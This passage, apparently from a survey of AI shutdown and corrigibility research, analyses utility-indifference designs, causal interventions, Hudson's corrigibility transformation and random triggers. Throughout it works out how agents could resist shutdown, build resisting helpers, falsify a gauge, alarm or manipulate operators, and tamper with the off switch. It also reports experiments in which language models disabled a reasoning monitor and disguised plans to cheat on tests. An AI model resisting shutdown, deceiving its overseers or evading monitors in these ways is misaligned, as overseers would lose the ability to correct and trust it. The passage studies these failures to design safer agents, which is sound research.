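Neutrality+ also has the lottery problem because it uses conditional expectations. Suppose shutdown can come early, before any payment, or late, and the agent scores each option by adding its expected payoff given early shutdown to its expected payoff given late shutdown. Honest work scores 0 + 10 = 10. The agent could instead buy a lottery ticket and set up a device that causes early shutdown if the ticket loses. Late shutdown would then occur only if the ticket wins, so this option scores 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 and the agent buys the ticket.

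Thornley accepts that Neutrality+ gives agents a reason to manage the news, and adapts the coin example to show it. An agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps. After a bad toss, it earns nothing in the third step and shuts down at the fourth. After a good toss, people will probably shut it down at the third step, but if they don't, it earns another $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after a good toss.

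| Outcome | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad toss, shutdown at step 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Good toss, shutdown at step 3 | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Good toss, shutdown at step 4 | 5 | 10% | 40% |

The agent earns 2 dollars given shutdown at step 3, with or without the robot. It expects 2.50 given shutdown at step 4 without the robot and about 3.33 with it, because a larger share of those worlds follow a good toss. The sum rises from 4.50 to about 5.33, so the agent builds the robot.

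Thornley nevertheless expects little trouble in practice, partly because the agent would have to commit to resisting shutdown before it learns the result of the toss. After a good toss, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 4 = 5, while resisting at a cost of $1 scores 0 + 3 = 3, so an agent that can't bind itself in advance doesn't resist.

Commitments also have a cost, which can deter the agent from making them. If the robot costs 1 dollar, building it scores only 3.33, so the agent does not build it. This protection is weak when the stakes are high. In this example, any price above about 42 cents deters the agent, but if the prize were 300 dollars instead of 3, the price would have to exceed about 42 dollars. In the lottery, the device would have to cost almost 500 units.

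Thornley adds that the agent will choose the cheapest kind of commitment, which will probably be easy to notice. Suppose the agent can build its robot secretly, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown, or save half a dollar by building it openly, with a 99 per cent chance. The agent gives no weight to the probability of immediate shutdown, so it builds the robot openly and people can stop it. This works as long as secrecy costs extra, and Thornley allows that the cheapest method may sometimes be hidden.

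For those cases, Thornley expects the agent to make a fairly harmless commitment to shut itself down at once on all but the very best news. After that, it has little more to gain by resisting shutdown when the best news arrives. This is a better argument for safety than for usefulness, since the agent, like the lottery player, would switch itself off nearly every time. It is also less reassuring if only people can send the shutdown signal, because the easiest way to get them to send it may be to alarm them, which is the destructive behaviour that Soares and colleagues warned about.

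Thorstad omits the requirement not to cause shutdown from the shutdown problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. But an agent that manages the news seeks shutdown when it is unlucky, whether or not it is dangerous. Thorstad mainly objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. That loss would be very large for an agent that gave up useful work for lottery tickets.

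Conditional expectations cause trouble even without a commitment. In a case that Thornley credits to Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt, the paperclip agent treats resisting shutdown and surviving as evidence of its power. Given that it resists and survives, it expects to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown scores 4.

Thornley replies that surviving without resisting is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent carry on, and adds that agents will probably be less sure about people than about their own power. A second reply is that success after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power than success after a determined one, so the agent would barely resist. In Thornley's example, the feeble attempt scores 11 and raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 10 to 10.01 per cent. This second reply relies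 on the same habit that causes the problem, because the agent chooses the feeble attempt for what its success would show about its power. A better reply is that this sort of evidence matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is, while the drawbacks of resisting remain.

An agent that manages the news also violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a coin toss between X and some third option Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Under Neutrality+ the preference can reverse, because mixing in Z changes the averages for each shutdown time. Others can exploit such an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so it may have a reason to rewrite its preferences, possibly into ones that favour resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that rewriting them would be difficult and resource-intensive,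 and that people could make it more so.

Early experiments have tested a simpler question, whether agents will accept lower scores to influence shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents*, updated in October 2026, reports on four language models trained with a reward that shrinks when a model keeps choosing the same shutdown time. In one test prompt, a model must summarise a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a later one, with a summary that scores 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent by writing a script, but this lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should refuse to write it.

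Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new reward lowered the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. The drop was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where doing so brought only a small benefit. But the prompt gives a definite score for each shutdown time, so a model has no chance to sort good luck and bad luck into different shutdown times. A model that always refused to write the script might still build the arm that presses the button on tails.

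## Intervening on the trigger

The lottery device benefits an agent that conditions because the agent treats an unpressed button as evidence that the ticket will win. An agent that sets the button's state by stipulation gets no such evidence. For example, the overheating robot left its fan off when it conditioned, but it runs the fan when it stipulates, because it then takes into account all the days on which it would overheat.

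### The rule of Olah and Taylor

The researcher Chris Olah thought of a rule of this kind, and Jessica Taylor helped to formalise it in the forum post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Under the rule, an agent pursues its goal but ignores whatever its actions achieve by way of one chosen variable, such as a button. A behaviour here means a probability distribution over actions, so choosing by the toss of a coin counts as a behaviour. For an agent whose actual behaviour is d, the score of a hypothetical behaviour d′ takes four steps:

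1. Draw an action A from d, and see in which state B the button ends up.
2. Draw another action A′ from d′.
3. Work out the outcome C of taking A′ with the button held at B by stipulation.
4. Average the utility of C over all such draws.

In symbols,

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The behaviour d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d, which makes d a best reply to itself. At least one such behaviour always exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, though computing one may be hard.

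The agent now gains nothing from the lottery device. Suppose again that money is equally useful whether the button is up or down. When the agent scores the plan with the ticket and the device, a separate draw sets the button's state, so the device cannot affect it. The ticket wins one time in a million with the button held in either position, so the plan scores 0.001, against 10 for honest work. In the wire example, all three rules for pressing score 5.5, which is their actual value.

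The post tests the rule on an agent with four possible actions. The operators press the button if the agent makes 10 paperclips. Utility is the number of paperclips if the button stays up, and depends on how promptly the agent shuts down if the button goes down.

| Action | Utility with the button held up | Utility with the button held down | What the action really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 0 (button stays up) |
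| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | 5 (button goes down) |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | 0 (operators press) |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | 9 (button stays up) |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Under the rule, no action remains the best choice if the agent always takes it. If the agent always shuts down at once, the button stays up, and with the button up it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button goes down, and it would do better to shut down. The only solution is to do each half the time. Both actions then score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but it actually earns 0 whether it shuts down or makes paperclips.

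A longer version has ten steps, and the agent can watch the button and stop when it goes down. It can make one paperclip per step, and the operators press after the eighth. After a press, utility is the number of steps the agent spends shut down. The post's proposed solution is an even mixture of stopping after 7 paperclips and stopping after 8, which scores 5. But this isn't a best reply to itself, as Taylor conceded in the discussion, because an agent that makes paperclips until it sees a press would score 6.

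A commenter worked out a stable mixed strategy. If p is the chance of a press, shutting down at once scores 10p, and making paperclips until a press scores 10(1 − p) + 2p. The two scores are equal at p = 5/9, so the agent makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. It scores about 5.6 but actually earns about 1.1.

### Two small games

The gap between score and real value is easiest to see in a matching game from the same discussion. The agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the agent gets 1 if the two bits differ. They never differ, so every behaviour is really worth 0. Under the rule, if the agent always picks 0, the opponent's bit is stipulated to be 0, so picking 1 would score more. More generally, if the agent leans towards either bit, the other one scores more. Only a fair coin toss is a best reply to itself. It scores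 0.5 because the agent evaluates each choice as if the opponent had copied a separate toss.

In the other game, the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button goes down if the coin lands heads and stays up if it lands tails. A paperclip is worth 3 with the button down, a staple is worth 2 with the button up, and anything else is worth 0. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which actually earns an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

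The agent always makes paperclips. A separate coin toss determines the stipulated button state, so the button is equally likely to be up or down whatever the agent has seen. Whether the agent saw heads or tails, a paperclip has an expected score of ½ × 3 = 1.5 and a staple ½ × 2 = 1. Following the coin it saw would produce each object half the time, for an expected score of only 1.25. The agent would be indifferent between following that coin and ignoring it only if the two objects were worth the same.

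### Heeding a warning without steering it

One reply in the discussion is that the agent is doing what the designers asked, because the coin matters only through the button and they told the agent to ignore effects that run through the button. The counter-reply is that the designers also wanted the agent to react to signs of a coming press without trying to influence it. For example, operators may reach for the button several turns before they press it, or may be more likely to press it after lightning has struck the machine. A well-built agent would take such signs as a hint that its goal is wrong and begin a safe shutdown early.

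The counter-reply is stronger, because the agent can't affect the coin. Following the coin would not steer anything, and ignoring it loses 1 unit per game without making the agent any safer. A robot that ignored an operator's hand in the same way would keep pouring molten metal as the hand moved towards the button.

In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), Armstrong looked for a better source for the button's state. The simplest version gives the button a fixed distribution that does not depend on the agent's real behaviour, which also removes the need to randomise. Taylor objected that such a distribution may have little to do with real life. If it comes from an imagined agent that acts at random, and nobody would bother to stop that agent, the real agent will be confident that its button is up and won't use any resources to check. The post's formula also conditions on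 the button's state, so the lottery device defeats it, as a later commenter found.

In Armstrong's next version, the agent updates the distribution on all its past actions and observations, but not on its current choice. This agent would follow the coin. Taylor liked the use of evidence but doubted that the agent would stay that way. Before the coin lands, it still treats the button as independent of the coin, so it scores "always paperclips" at 1.5 and "follow the coin" at 1.25. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.25 to rebuild itself as an agent that ignores the coin.

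### A button that moves by itself

Intervening on the button cuts it off from its causes, including the operator's actions. If the intervention holds the button down, the agent plans for a world in which it is down even though nobody chose to press it. If the intervention holds the button up, the agent plans for a world in which an operator pushes it and nothing happens.

If the button fails, operators will try something stronger, such as bombs, the example Taylor uses in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). An agent that expects bombs whenever people try to press the button has a reason to keep them from wanting to press it, which is the kind of manipulation that indifference should prevent. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic.

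The mismatch between the button and the person pressing it also leads to bad bets, as a commenter pointed out about *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. This later forum post proposes an agent made of two subagents, each with a veto. One maximises the normal goal with the button held up, and the other maximises the shutdown goal with the button held down. The vetoes are meant to stop the agent from closing off either option, for example by building helpers that resist shutdown. But the agent will bet that the button moves independently of the person pressing it, and will lose money to anyone who knows the two are linked.

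The overheating robot would lose money in the same way under Olah and Taylor's rule. Its operator pushes the button on 9 days in 100. The robot treats the operator's push and the button's position as independent, so it puts the chance that the operator pushes and the button stays up at 0.09 × 0.91, or about 8 per cent. It would therefore pay up to 8 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if this happens, although it never does. To fix this, someone in the comments on the proposal suggested adding a third subagent that only bets and uses an unaltered model of the world, but had no argument either way on whether this would make the agent care about the button again.

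*Stop button*, another forum post, moves the stipulation from the button's state to the person's wish to press it. What the person's hand does then matches the button's state. However, the agent has a reason to build an elaborate system for detecting whether people want to press the button, and its world model must contain something that can be identified as the wish.

### Equal weights and their limits

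Randomising isn't an unavoidable cost of intervening. It arises because the rule takes the button's state from the agent's own behaviour. *Human Control* analyses a simpler design, which it credits to Taylor and calls causal indifference. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no shutdown request)] + E[R_S | do(shutdown request)],

where R_N rewards normal work and R_S rewards a proper shutdown. The weights are fixed, so no behaviour has to be a best reply to itself. In the matching game, for instance, the agent could simply pick 0 every time.

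The agent still prepares for a shutdown, as it did with fixed weights under conditioning. The robot writes the code that halts its machinery and avoids building helpers that would ignore a shutdown request. But it can no longer raise both averages with a lottery ticket.

*Human Control* proves that causal indifference leads to proper obedience under two assumptions. The first is that the agent obeys under at least one policy. The second is that the agent's best policy is cautious and leaves the person vigilant. Under a cautious policy, shutting the agent down does no harm. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.

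Vigilance is a strong assumption, and the paper gives a case where it fails. A person is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. The agent gains nothing by changing the request, but it manipulates the person because doing so brings a little extra reward. As a result, the person sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want. Their average utility is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would have given them 0.

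### Path-specific objectives

Causal influence diagrams, the arrow diagrams used earlier to test for an incentive to control an event, also make the distinction between heeding and steering precise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) distinguishes this control incentive from a response incentive, which an agent has if every optimal policy reacts to the event. Under the counter-reply above, the agent should have a response incentive on the warning but no control incentive on the button.

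They also use a nested counterfactual, which combines two hypotheticals in one quantity. Suppose a system recommends posts, and both the posts and the user's opinions affect how often the user clicks. One nested counterfactual is the number of clicks a political post would get from a user with the opinions they would have had after seeing only apolitical posts. A system that maximises this number can't gain by changing the user's opinions.

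Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a training method, and present Taylor's rule as a special case. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. To score an action:

1. Choose a default action, or a default policy for several steps.
2. Work out how the delicate part would develop under the default.
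3. Score the real action with the delicate part held to that course and everything else free to respond.

In the staple and paperclip game, the button's stipulated state is the one it would have had in the same world, with the same coin flip, after the default action. The button is therefore down after heads and up after tails, so the agent follows the coin and earns the full 2.5. The agent still gains nothing by building the lottery device, because the default action does not include building it. Taylor's rule draws the button's state from a separate run of the world, so the state need not match the coin in the agent's world.

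The method does not fully resolve Taylor's worry about stability. If the default is to stand idle, the robot that floods the workshop scores its plan as if the button would stay unpressed. A moment later it sees a hand reaching for the button, and if it restarts the comparison from that point, it takes the hand into account. The robot that made the plan would have preferred a successor that ignored the hand.

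Keeping the coin also requires knowing what the button would have done in this particular world. Farquhar and colleagues warn that no experiment can reveal this for effects that span more than one time step, though it can be calculated in a simulation or estimated with further assumptions. Designers must also know which events cause which, be able to observe at least some of the delicate part, and decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral choice. To set the delicate part's course, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a trusted default policy, a rule for how that part usually changes, or its present state held fixed.

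A small experiment illustrates the last option. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent that scores its plans with the person's position held fixed at its current value takes the long path. If this agent acts at random a tenth of the time and knocks the person in by accident, the person's current position changes and the agent then takes the short path, even though it had no reason to cause the change.

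The method also depends on what they call stability (in a different sense from Taylor's), meaning that actions chosen without an incentive to affect the delicate part must be unlikely to damage it. Their other experiment deliberately breaks this assumption with a simulated recommendation service whose users grow fonder of whatever topics they see. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An off button might fail similarly if the robot's ordinary work wore out the button's wiring.

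### Hudson's option to refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation scores each action as if the agent could and would refuse any update to its goal without penalty. This assumption is about how the agent responds to an update request, so the request keeps its usual causes and the agent need not imagine a button that moves by itself.

The agent can actually refuse, so it can learn from experience what happens when it does. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the agent can learn about both from either kind of run. Because the agent itself decides whether to refuse, its refusal is not evidence about whether it was lucky. If a device sends a shutdown request whenever the lottery ticket loses, the agent scores the plan as if it refused the request and went on with a losing ticket, so the score is again 0.001.

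Hudson proves that, until the first request arrives, the changed agent serves the original goal as well as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that two agents with different goals get the same results from the same action. People may break the second assumption by treating the two agents differently, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with the agent that accepts updates.

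Supposing refusal means that no shutdown ever takes effect in the branch that sets the score, so the robot would again leave out the code that halts its machinery. Hudson answers that designers can put such concerns into the original goal. For helpers, Hudson adds a penalty for building agents that would not accept updates, which requires a list of the actions that build such agents.

In one grid-world experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. Only one tile belonged to the official channel for shutdown requests, and each had a button that disabled it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the unofficial tile. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted an official shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, or 92 per cent when the unofficial tile was already off, which is about as often as the official tile sent a request. Agents trained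 in four other ways accepted an official shutdown in less than 10 per cent of runs. One of the four had no option to refuse, and it disabled the official tile in 62 to 80 per cent of runs, so removing that option only made the agent resist at an earlier step.

In a second grid world, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made the agent leave unripe fruit alone. The transformed agent accepted 95 to 98 per cent of these updates, while an ordinary agent accepted about 5 per cent. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent where fruit was scarce.

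Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using 64 programming problems whose tests a model could pass only by cheating. A monitor read each model's reasoning and would shut the model down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt offered a way to disable the monitor, the models used it 73 per cent of the time. When Hudson instead told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do so, the figure fell to 1 per cent. This is weak evidence for the method, because the prompt directly forbade disabling the monitor. The drop in disguised reasoning, from 17 per cent to 0.1, is stronger evidence, because the prompt's statement of the goal didn't mention disguise. But nearly all of that drop came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, whose rate fell from 47 per cent to 0.2.

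## Random physical events and human decisions as triggers

The do-operation exists only in a model of the world. To get a similar effect in a real machine, designers can let a random physical event move the button on rare occasions. On those occasions, the button's position does not depend on the operator or the agent's luck. This works only if the agent cannot predict or alter the event.

### Why Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement

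In 2010, Armstrong argued for using a quantum measurement instead of an ordinary coin toss, partly because the probabilities of its outcomes stay constant whatever the agent learns beforehand.

The other reason concerns the compensation term, −U(E1) + U(E0). Calculating U(E0) involves dividing a probability-weighted sum of utilities by the total probability of E0. If the agent finds out in advance that X will be 1, every world in E0 has probability 0, and the average becomes zero divided by zero. (The 2010 report has "utility of X = 1" for the upper zero, but the formula needs X = 0.)

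The effect depends on what the program does when it can't compute an average. Suppose X = 1 stops the factory robot, and a day's work is worth 100 and a day at a standstill 0. If the program enters 0 for the missing average, the compensation is 0 instead of 100. A robot that foresees a stop then expects a day worth 0, and would give up almost 100 units to change the outcome. The program could instead keep the last average it computed, but that figure goes out of date. If a machine breaks down and tomorrow's work is now worth only 60, the stored compensation still makes a stop worth 100, so the robot prefers to be stopped.

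An ordinary coin toss also causes a problem when worlds are sorted by shared history. If the laws of physics fix how the coin lands, two worlds with the same history up to the toss have the same result. Each class then contains only heads or only tails, so the compensation term is undefined from the start. Designers can avoid this by counting as history only what the agent can observe, but the design then depends on the limits of the agent's senses. A quantum measurement leaves both outcomes in every class, at least on the usual view that nothing before the measurement settles its result.

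A constant probability also makes the design easier to check. Armstrong proves that when X is independent of everything before it, the average of v over any group of classes, however coarse, is the same for X = 1 and X = 0. People who understand only a crude version of the agent's utility function could therefore check that the design is still in force. This check fails when the trigger is a human decision. In the example with good and bad news, the corrected values were 2 after good news and 0 after bad. If a coin toss decides X, the average is 1 for either outcome. If an operator presses in 10 per cent of cases with good news and 90 per cent of cases with bad news, the average is 0.2 in worlds where the operator presses and 1.8 in the others, even though the agent is indifferent after either kind of news.

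### What an agent could predict or alter

Armstrong's second choice was a coin toss "in a chaotic environment". Designers might also think of a computer's random-number generator, or of a person.

| Source | Could the agent predict it? | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum measurement | Only the odds | Not the result, but perhaps the device or the wiring |
| Coin in a chaotic setting | With precise enough measurements | Yes, but it can choose the result only if it can predict it |
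| Pseudo-random generator | Perfectly, if it finds the seed | Yes, if it can replace the seed |
| Human decision | Partly, and better with experience | Yes, by honest or dishonest means |

In a chaotic setting, small errors grow quickly. If a coin bounces 20 times and each bounce doubles any error in the agent's measurement of the coin's position, the agent needs about a million times the precision to predict the result that it would need without the bounces. This makes the result hard to predict for an agent with poor instruments, but less so for the very capable agents that indifference designs are meant for.

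A pseudo-random generator computes its output from a starting number called the seed. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who discovers the initial inputs can predict the output perfectly. Statistical tests don't reveal the problem. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who replaces a generator with a memory stick of random bits recorded earlier. The output looks random to the user, but the attacker knows all of it.

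Even a quantum measurement is a poor trigger if the agent can choose which measurement counts. If the agent wants a result that has a probability of one-half and can run the device ten times, it will see that result at least once with probability 1,023/1,024. The design therefore has to specify one measurement at a fixed time.

Physicists can now certify that random bits were unpredictable, given certain assumptions. Kavuri and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) run a public service based on a Bell test, in which two stations about 110 metres apart measure pairs of entangled photons. Of the service's first 7,454 attempts, 7,434 each produced 512 certified bits. The guarantee assumes that no signal travels faster than light, that each station's choice of measurement is independent of the devices, that the timings and distances are correct, and that the recording equipment is accurate and secure.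 In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (*Nature*, 2025), Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues certified 71,313 bits from a quantum computer that they accessed over the internet and did not have to trust. Their guarantee holds only against adversaries with a limited set of strategies and limited classical computing power. *Certified Randomness Generation against Quantum Adversaries via Energy Constraints* (2026) relies on energy limits instead.

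According to Amer and colleagues, the assumptions about the adversary in protocols like Liu's need to hold only while the protocol runs. But certification doesn't keep the bits secret afterwards, and an agent could read bits published by a public service like anyone else. Certification also doesn't protect the wire between the random device and the off button. Biyani and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. An agent that can do this doesn't need to predict a measurement.

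### Rare events that move the button

Taylor sets out a design with stand-in events in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*. An invisible mechanism sits behind the off button, and a three-sided die controls it. (In practice the die could be a quantum event.) Taking a probability of one in a million for each rare result, the mechanism works as follows:

- With probability one in a million, it holds the button up, even if someone pushes.
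- With probability one in a million, it pulls the button down, even if nobody pushes.
- Otherwise it does nothing, and the button moves in the ordinary way.

The agent can see the button but not the die. Let Ua be the utility function for normal work, Ub the one for a proper shutdown, and q a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The agent's utility is q × Ua if the mechanism holds the button up, (1 − q) × Ub if the mechanism pulls it down, and 0 if the mechanism does nothing.

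The robot now has no reason to lock the control room or press the button itself. Only the two rare cases affect its utility, and in both the mechanism overrides any force on the button. But a real press still works because of what the robot can infer from the button's position.

| Operator | Button | What the mechanism may have done | Goal that the robot pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't push | Stays up | Nothing, or held it up | Normal work |
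| Doesn't push | Goes down | Pulled it down | Shutdown |
| Pushes | Goes down | Nothing, or pulled it down | Shutdown |
| Pushes | Stays up | Held it up | Normal work |

Almost every time an operator pushes the button down, the mechanism has done nothing, and the robot's utility is 0 whatever the robot does. But the robot can't rule out that the mechanism was pulling too. Its behaviour affects its utility only in that case, so it shuts down.

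The die is independent of everything else, so the design ranks actions the same way as intervening on the button with weights q and 1 − q. Taylor notes that with q at one-half, the agent will gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen the button. Suppose a press would switch the robot to a different product. Cutting its steel early earns 12 if the button stays up and 0 if it goes down, while waiting earns 10 either way. Cutting early scores 6, so the robot waits. If the real chance of a press is only 1 per cent, waiting is a mistake, because cutting early would earn 11.88 on average. Setting q to 0.99 corrects the mistake, but designers must then estimate the chance of a press. With q very close to 1, the robot hardly prepares for a press at all, and the design becomes a variant of the original utility indifference.

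The die's result also has to stay hidden from the robot. If a pseudo-random generator replaced the die and the robot found the seed, it would know on all but about two days in a million that nothing it did would count. On those days it would have no reason to work, or to shut down if an operator pressed the button. On a day when it knew the mechanism would hold the button up, it would work normally, knowing that any push would fail.

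### When a press fails

Armstrong's early proposals treated "the mechanism holds the button up" as interchangeable with "the human declines to press". Armstrong later rejected this, crediting Taylor and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with making the difference clear. A human who declines to press is content to let the agent continue, but if the mechanism holds the button up, the human may have pushed it and found that it didn't work. An alarmed human will then turn to something like Taylor's bombs, which the agent has a reason to prepare for or prevent.

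Suppose a gauge shows that the robot is overheating on 9 days in 100, and the operator pushes the button on those days. The heat is dangerous to people but does not reduce the robot's output, which is 100 units a day. Because the die is independent of the gauge, the operator also pushes on 9 per cent of the days when the mechanism holds the button up. The operator then cuts the power, and output falls to 0. Normal work therefore yields an average of only 91 units over the days when the button is held up, which are the days that count. Falsifying the gauge reduces output by 3 units but prevents the power cuts, so it raises that average to 97.

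The robot falsifies the gauge every day, although the mechanism holds the button up on only one day in a million. It would do so as long as falsifying lost it less than 9 units. A robot that conditions on an unpressed button has no reason to falsify the gauge, because it considers only days when the operator is content, and on those days honesty is worth 100 units and falsification 97.

The mechanism may also pull the button down when nobody wanted a shutdown. People will then try to restart the robot, but its utility in this case depends on a proper shutdown, so it may have a reason to make restarting difficult.

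Taylor already thought it unrealistic to tell operators to leave the robot alone after a failed press, and it would also be dangerous. Suppose ordinary faults also make the button fail once in every 10,000 pushes. For each push that the mechanism blocks, about 100 would fail because of a fault. In nearly every case where operators followed the instruction, they would be letting a robot with a faulty button keep running.

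### The conflict between control and freedom from influence

A human decision is easy to influence, and a quantum event doesn't reflect what anyone wants. This suggests a general argument about triggers:

1. People control an agent through a trigger only if the trigger follows their judgement, so that a different judgement would have led to a different result.
2. The agent can influence their judgement.
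3. If it does, it also influences any trigger that follows their judgement.
4. Therefore, a trigger beyond the agent's influence does not follow people's judgement and gives them no control.

The premise that the agent can influence the relevant judgement is hard to deny wherever people want to respond to surprises. An off button requires people to judge the agent's conduct, and the agent can influence any such judgement by behaving differently. Operators could prevent this influence by deciding in advance. For example, they could write down before a robot starts whether it should stop at noon, and seal the note in an envelope. This is a real human judgement that the robot can't affect, but it doesn't help if the robot floods the workshop at eleven, because the operators made it without seeing what the robot would do.

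The premise about control is weaker, because it assumes that a single event determines both which utility function counts and how the robot behaves. In the stand-in design, the die determines the first and the button's position determines the second. The die cannot be influenced, and the button follows the operator's judgement in all but the rare cases, so the design avoids the argument as stated. The drawback is the mismatch, since the robot plans for an operator whose pushes have no effect.

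Armstrong's original idea was to let chance decide only whether a human's decision takes effect. The operator presses the button as usual, and a rare quantum event may stop the press from changing the agent's goal. The agent can still influence the operator's decision. Suppose a press takes effect with probability c, and the agent can lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.2. It then lowers the chance of an effective press by 0.3 × c. If c is 0.99, the reduction is 0.297. If c is 0.01, the reduction is only 0.003, but 99 presses in 100 do nothing. Lowering c therefore reduces the agent's influence and the operator's control in the same proportion.

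Compensating the robot for the quantum event still leaves it with a reason to prevent the press. The compensation makes a press that takes effect worth as much to the robot as a press that fails. If the operator cuts the power after half of all failed presses, a failed press leaves the robot with an average of 50 units, so a press is worth 50 whether or not it takes effect. A day without a press is worth 100. The robot is therefore indifferent to the quantum event but would give up as much as 50 units to prevent the press. It would be indifferent to both only if people behaved after a failed press as though they had never pressed.

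Hudson uses a similar random step to supply training data, not to protect anyone's decision. During training, when an agent accepts an update, the update takes effect only with some probability, so the agent can keep learning what happens without it. But the data come from cases where people asked for a change and didn't get it. If people respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the loss of power lowers the agent's score, and the robot with the gauge again compares 91 for honesty with 97 for falsification.

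Another reply is to accept the argument but deny that a trigger should be beyond influence. Thorstad's point about agents that encourage shutdown to avert a catastrophe also applies in less dramatic cases. A robot that leaves its gauge uncovered makes a button press more likely on hot days than if it covered the gauge, so the press is riggable under Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition, even though the operators want an accurate gauge. Under that definition, a true warning and a lie are equivalent if they change the probability of a press by the same amount. A ban on all influence would stop the robot from reporting its own faults.

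This is the best reply to the argument, because it keeps the operator's decision as the trigger and requires only that the robot have nothing to gain by distorting that decision. It is hard to remove this gain without creating another. Soares and colleagues' compensated button removes the gain from changing the probability of a press, but it leads to the lottery problem.

Armstrong later proposed correcting the weights on the two goals after the agent acts. If the robot lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.2 by locking the door, the correction adds 0.3 to the weight on shutdown and subtracts 0.3 from the weight on normal work, whether or not anyone then presses the button.

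| Button | Probability after locking | Weight on normal work | Weight on shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Goes down | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

The average weight on shutdown is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.5, the same as before the robot locked the door. Unlike a robot with a stand-in event, this robot also keeps accurate beliefs about the operator. But it no longer does quite what the operator chose. If the button stays up, it still has some reason to shut down, and if the button goes down, the negative weight rewards it for undoing its own work. Armstrong also described a version that keeps the weights between 0 and 1 through more complicated adjustments. In either version, he expected the agent to usually do better when its goal matched what people had chosen, which would give it a reason to leave the door unlocked.

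## Acting as if an improbable event were certain

The stand-in mechanism moves or holds the robot's button on about two days in a million, and the robot earns utility only on those days. Since the robot can't tell which days they are, it behaves every day as if today were one of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. The agent behaves as if an event could never happen, because nothing it values depends on the worlds where it does. Here the event is "the mechanism does nothing", which has a probability of 99.9998 per cent.

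Suppose an agent can stake 1,000 units on a coin landing tails to win 1. An agent certain that the coin can't land heads would take the bet. So would an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same total reward on heads whether or not it bets, because betting gains it 1 unit on tails and loses it nothing on heads. An ordinary agent that knows the coin is fair would refuse, since the bet's expected value is ½ × 1 − ½ × 1,000 = −499.5 units.

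### Why the two agents behave alike

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this in general as their Theorem 13. Let Z be an unriggable event, R a reward function and c any constant. An agent that maximises R and acts as if Z were impossible behaves the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that gets c if Z happens and R if it doesn't. The proof compares the value of a policy π to each agent after a history h:

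1. The agent that rules out Z keeps only the histories without Z and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. To this agent, π is worth D(π) = E[R × I | h, π] / P(not Z | h, π), where I is the indicator of "not Z".
2. Because Z is unriggable, the denominator is the same for every policy. Write it as 1 − z, where z is the probability of Z given h.
3. The other agent gets c with probability z and R in the remaining worlds. To this agent, π is worth cz + E[R × I | h, π].
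4. By the first two steps, that equals cz + (1 − z) × D(π).
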